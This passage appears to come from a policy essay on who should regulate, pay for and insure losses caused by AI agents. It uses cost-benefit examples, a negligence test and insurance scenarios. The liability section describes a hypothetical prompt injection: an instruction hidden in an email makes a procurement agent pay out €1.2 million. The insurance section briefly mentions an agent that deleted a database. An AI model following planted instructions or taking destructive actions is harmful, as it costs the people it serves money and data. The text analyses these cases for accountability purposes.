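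The strongest argument for binding duties is that operators do not bear all the harm their agents cause. Suppose a security control would cost a company €30,000 a year, and that without it the company can expect to lose €10,000 a year and its suppliers €100,000. The control is worth its cost overall, but the company saves €20,000 a year by leaving it out. Guidance would not change this calculation, but a fine or a duty to compensate the suppliers would.

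Operators have also neglected controls that mainly protect themselves. In the EMA survey described earlier, only about a third of companies had put least privilege in place, despite years of official advice. Someone can believe that familiar controls work and still want them to be mandatory, and some of the professionals Johnson interviewed also complained about the lack of federal oversight.

Voluntary standards can become binding in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require them. A company that gave an agent broad access to its finance system might then have to explain in court why it ignored the six agencies' advice. This gives operators a reason to follow good guidance even without new legislation. However, a standard can give lasting market power to the company whose design NIST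 adopts, especially for agent identity, even if the standard is voluntary.

Binding duties would do the least damage if they required results that are unlikely to become outdated. A law could require operators to know which agents they run, to be able to stop them, and to limit what each agent can spend or delete, using controls outside the model. Guidance could explain how to meet these duties and be updated as often as necessary. Even these duties would burden small companies more than large ones, so they should probably depend on how much harm an agent could do to others.

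### Who should pay for the loss

Rules set in advance are one way to make companies careful. Liability is another, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose the procurement agent loses €1.2 million in six hours, as in the earlier example with a €5,000 cap and no delay. The attacker hid an instruction in an email. The mail tool should have removed hidden text, but an update had broken that feature, and the model followed the instruction.

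The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test for negligence in such cases. A party is careless if it omits a precaution for which

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose such an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, so the expected loss is €60,000. The costs and effects in the table are invented to show how the test works.

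| Party | Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented at this company | Expected loss prevented at all customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | An eight-hour delay on payments | €5,000 | €60,000 | Not applicable |
| Tool supplier | A test of every update, which cuts the risk from 5% to 4% | €20,000 | €12,000 | €3.6 million across 300 similar customers |
| Model provider | Extra training, which cuts the risk from 5% to 4.5% | €5 million | €6,000 | €60 million across 10,000 similar customers |

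The operator fails the test most clearly, because delaying the payment would have cost little and prevented the whole loss. The other two precautions look wasteful if a court considers only this company, but are easily worthwhile if it counts the benefit to all customers. If courts judge each case separately, they may demand too little from the businesses whose mistakes affect the most people. The savings also overlap, because once every operator delays its payments, extra training prevents far less financial loss. Training still helps prevent data leaks, which delaying payments cannot undo.

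This suggests that the operator should usually bear the loss first, because it chose the agent's permissions and an outsider harmed by the agent can identify it more easily than its suppliers. The operator could then recover a share from the tool supplier for the broken update, or from the model provider if the model was less resistant than advertised. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable to a customer for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

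Recovering that share may be difficult. Software contracts often limit a vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid, so a company that pays €6,000 a year for its mail tool might recover €6,000 of its €1.2 million. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets individuals claim compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data, but it does not let companies claim for financial losses. The European Commission has also withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

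Making the model provider pay for every loss would protect small customers with weak contracts, but operators would then have little reason to cap payments, and the provider cannot see or change those caps. If the operator uses a freely downloadable model, there may be no provider with the money to pay. Liability also depends on evidence, and an injured supplier may never see the logs needed to establish what happened.

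### Insurance

Insurance can spread a loss that would bankrupt one company, and an insurer can act somewhat like a regulator by charging less to customers with payment limits and good logs. It can change its requirements faster than a legislature can change the law. But many insurers are moving away from covering AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers have not checked their cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

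Cyber insurance has a different problem. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, point out that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and when to pay for one. Hijacking an agent may fit such a definition. The PocketOS deletion may not, if the agent had permission to use the database and no attacker was involved. If a company has both cyber and liability insurance, the cyber insurer could refuse to pay because nobody broke in, and the liability insurer could refuse because AI caused the loss.

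Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing €120,000. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or €1.2 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and fail on the same day once a century, the average cost is still €1.2 million a year, but it comes as a single bill of €120 million, which would bankrupt an insurer that had charged only for the average.

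Something similar has happened with static software. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was caused by a faulty update to ordinary security software that many organisations ran, although Kurtz and Krawiecka blame an ungoverned automated agent. They estimate the losses at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion. An insurer can limit the danger of one fault affecting many customers at once by covering customers that use different models, although those models may share weaknesses.

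Some start-ups see an opportunity in insurers' AI exclusions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, which raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Having to pay for harmful actions it misses gives Harbor a strong reason to monitor well, but also a reason to block too much. Its $10 million would cover little of the losses if one attack affected many customers.

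Insurance cannot replace liability, because a company only insures against losses it would otherwise bear. If a company's AI agent leaks a supplier's file and the supplier has no legal claim, the company has no reason to buy cover for the supplier's loss, and its insurer has no reason to ask how well it protects the supplier's data.
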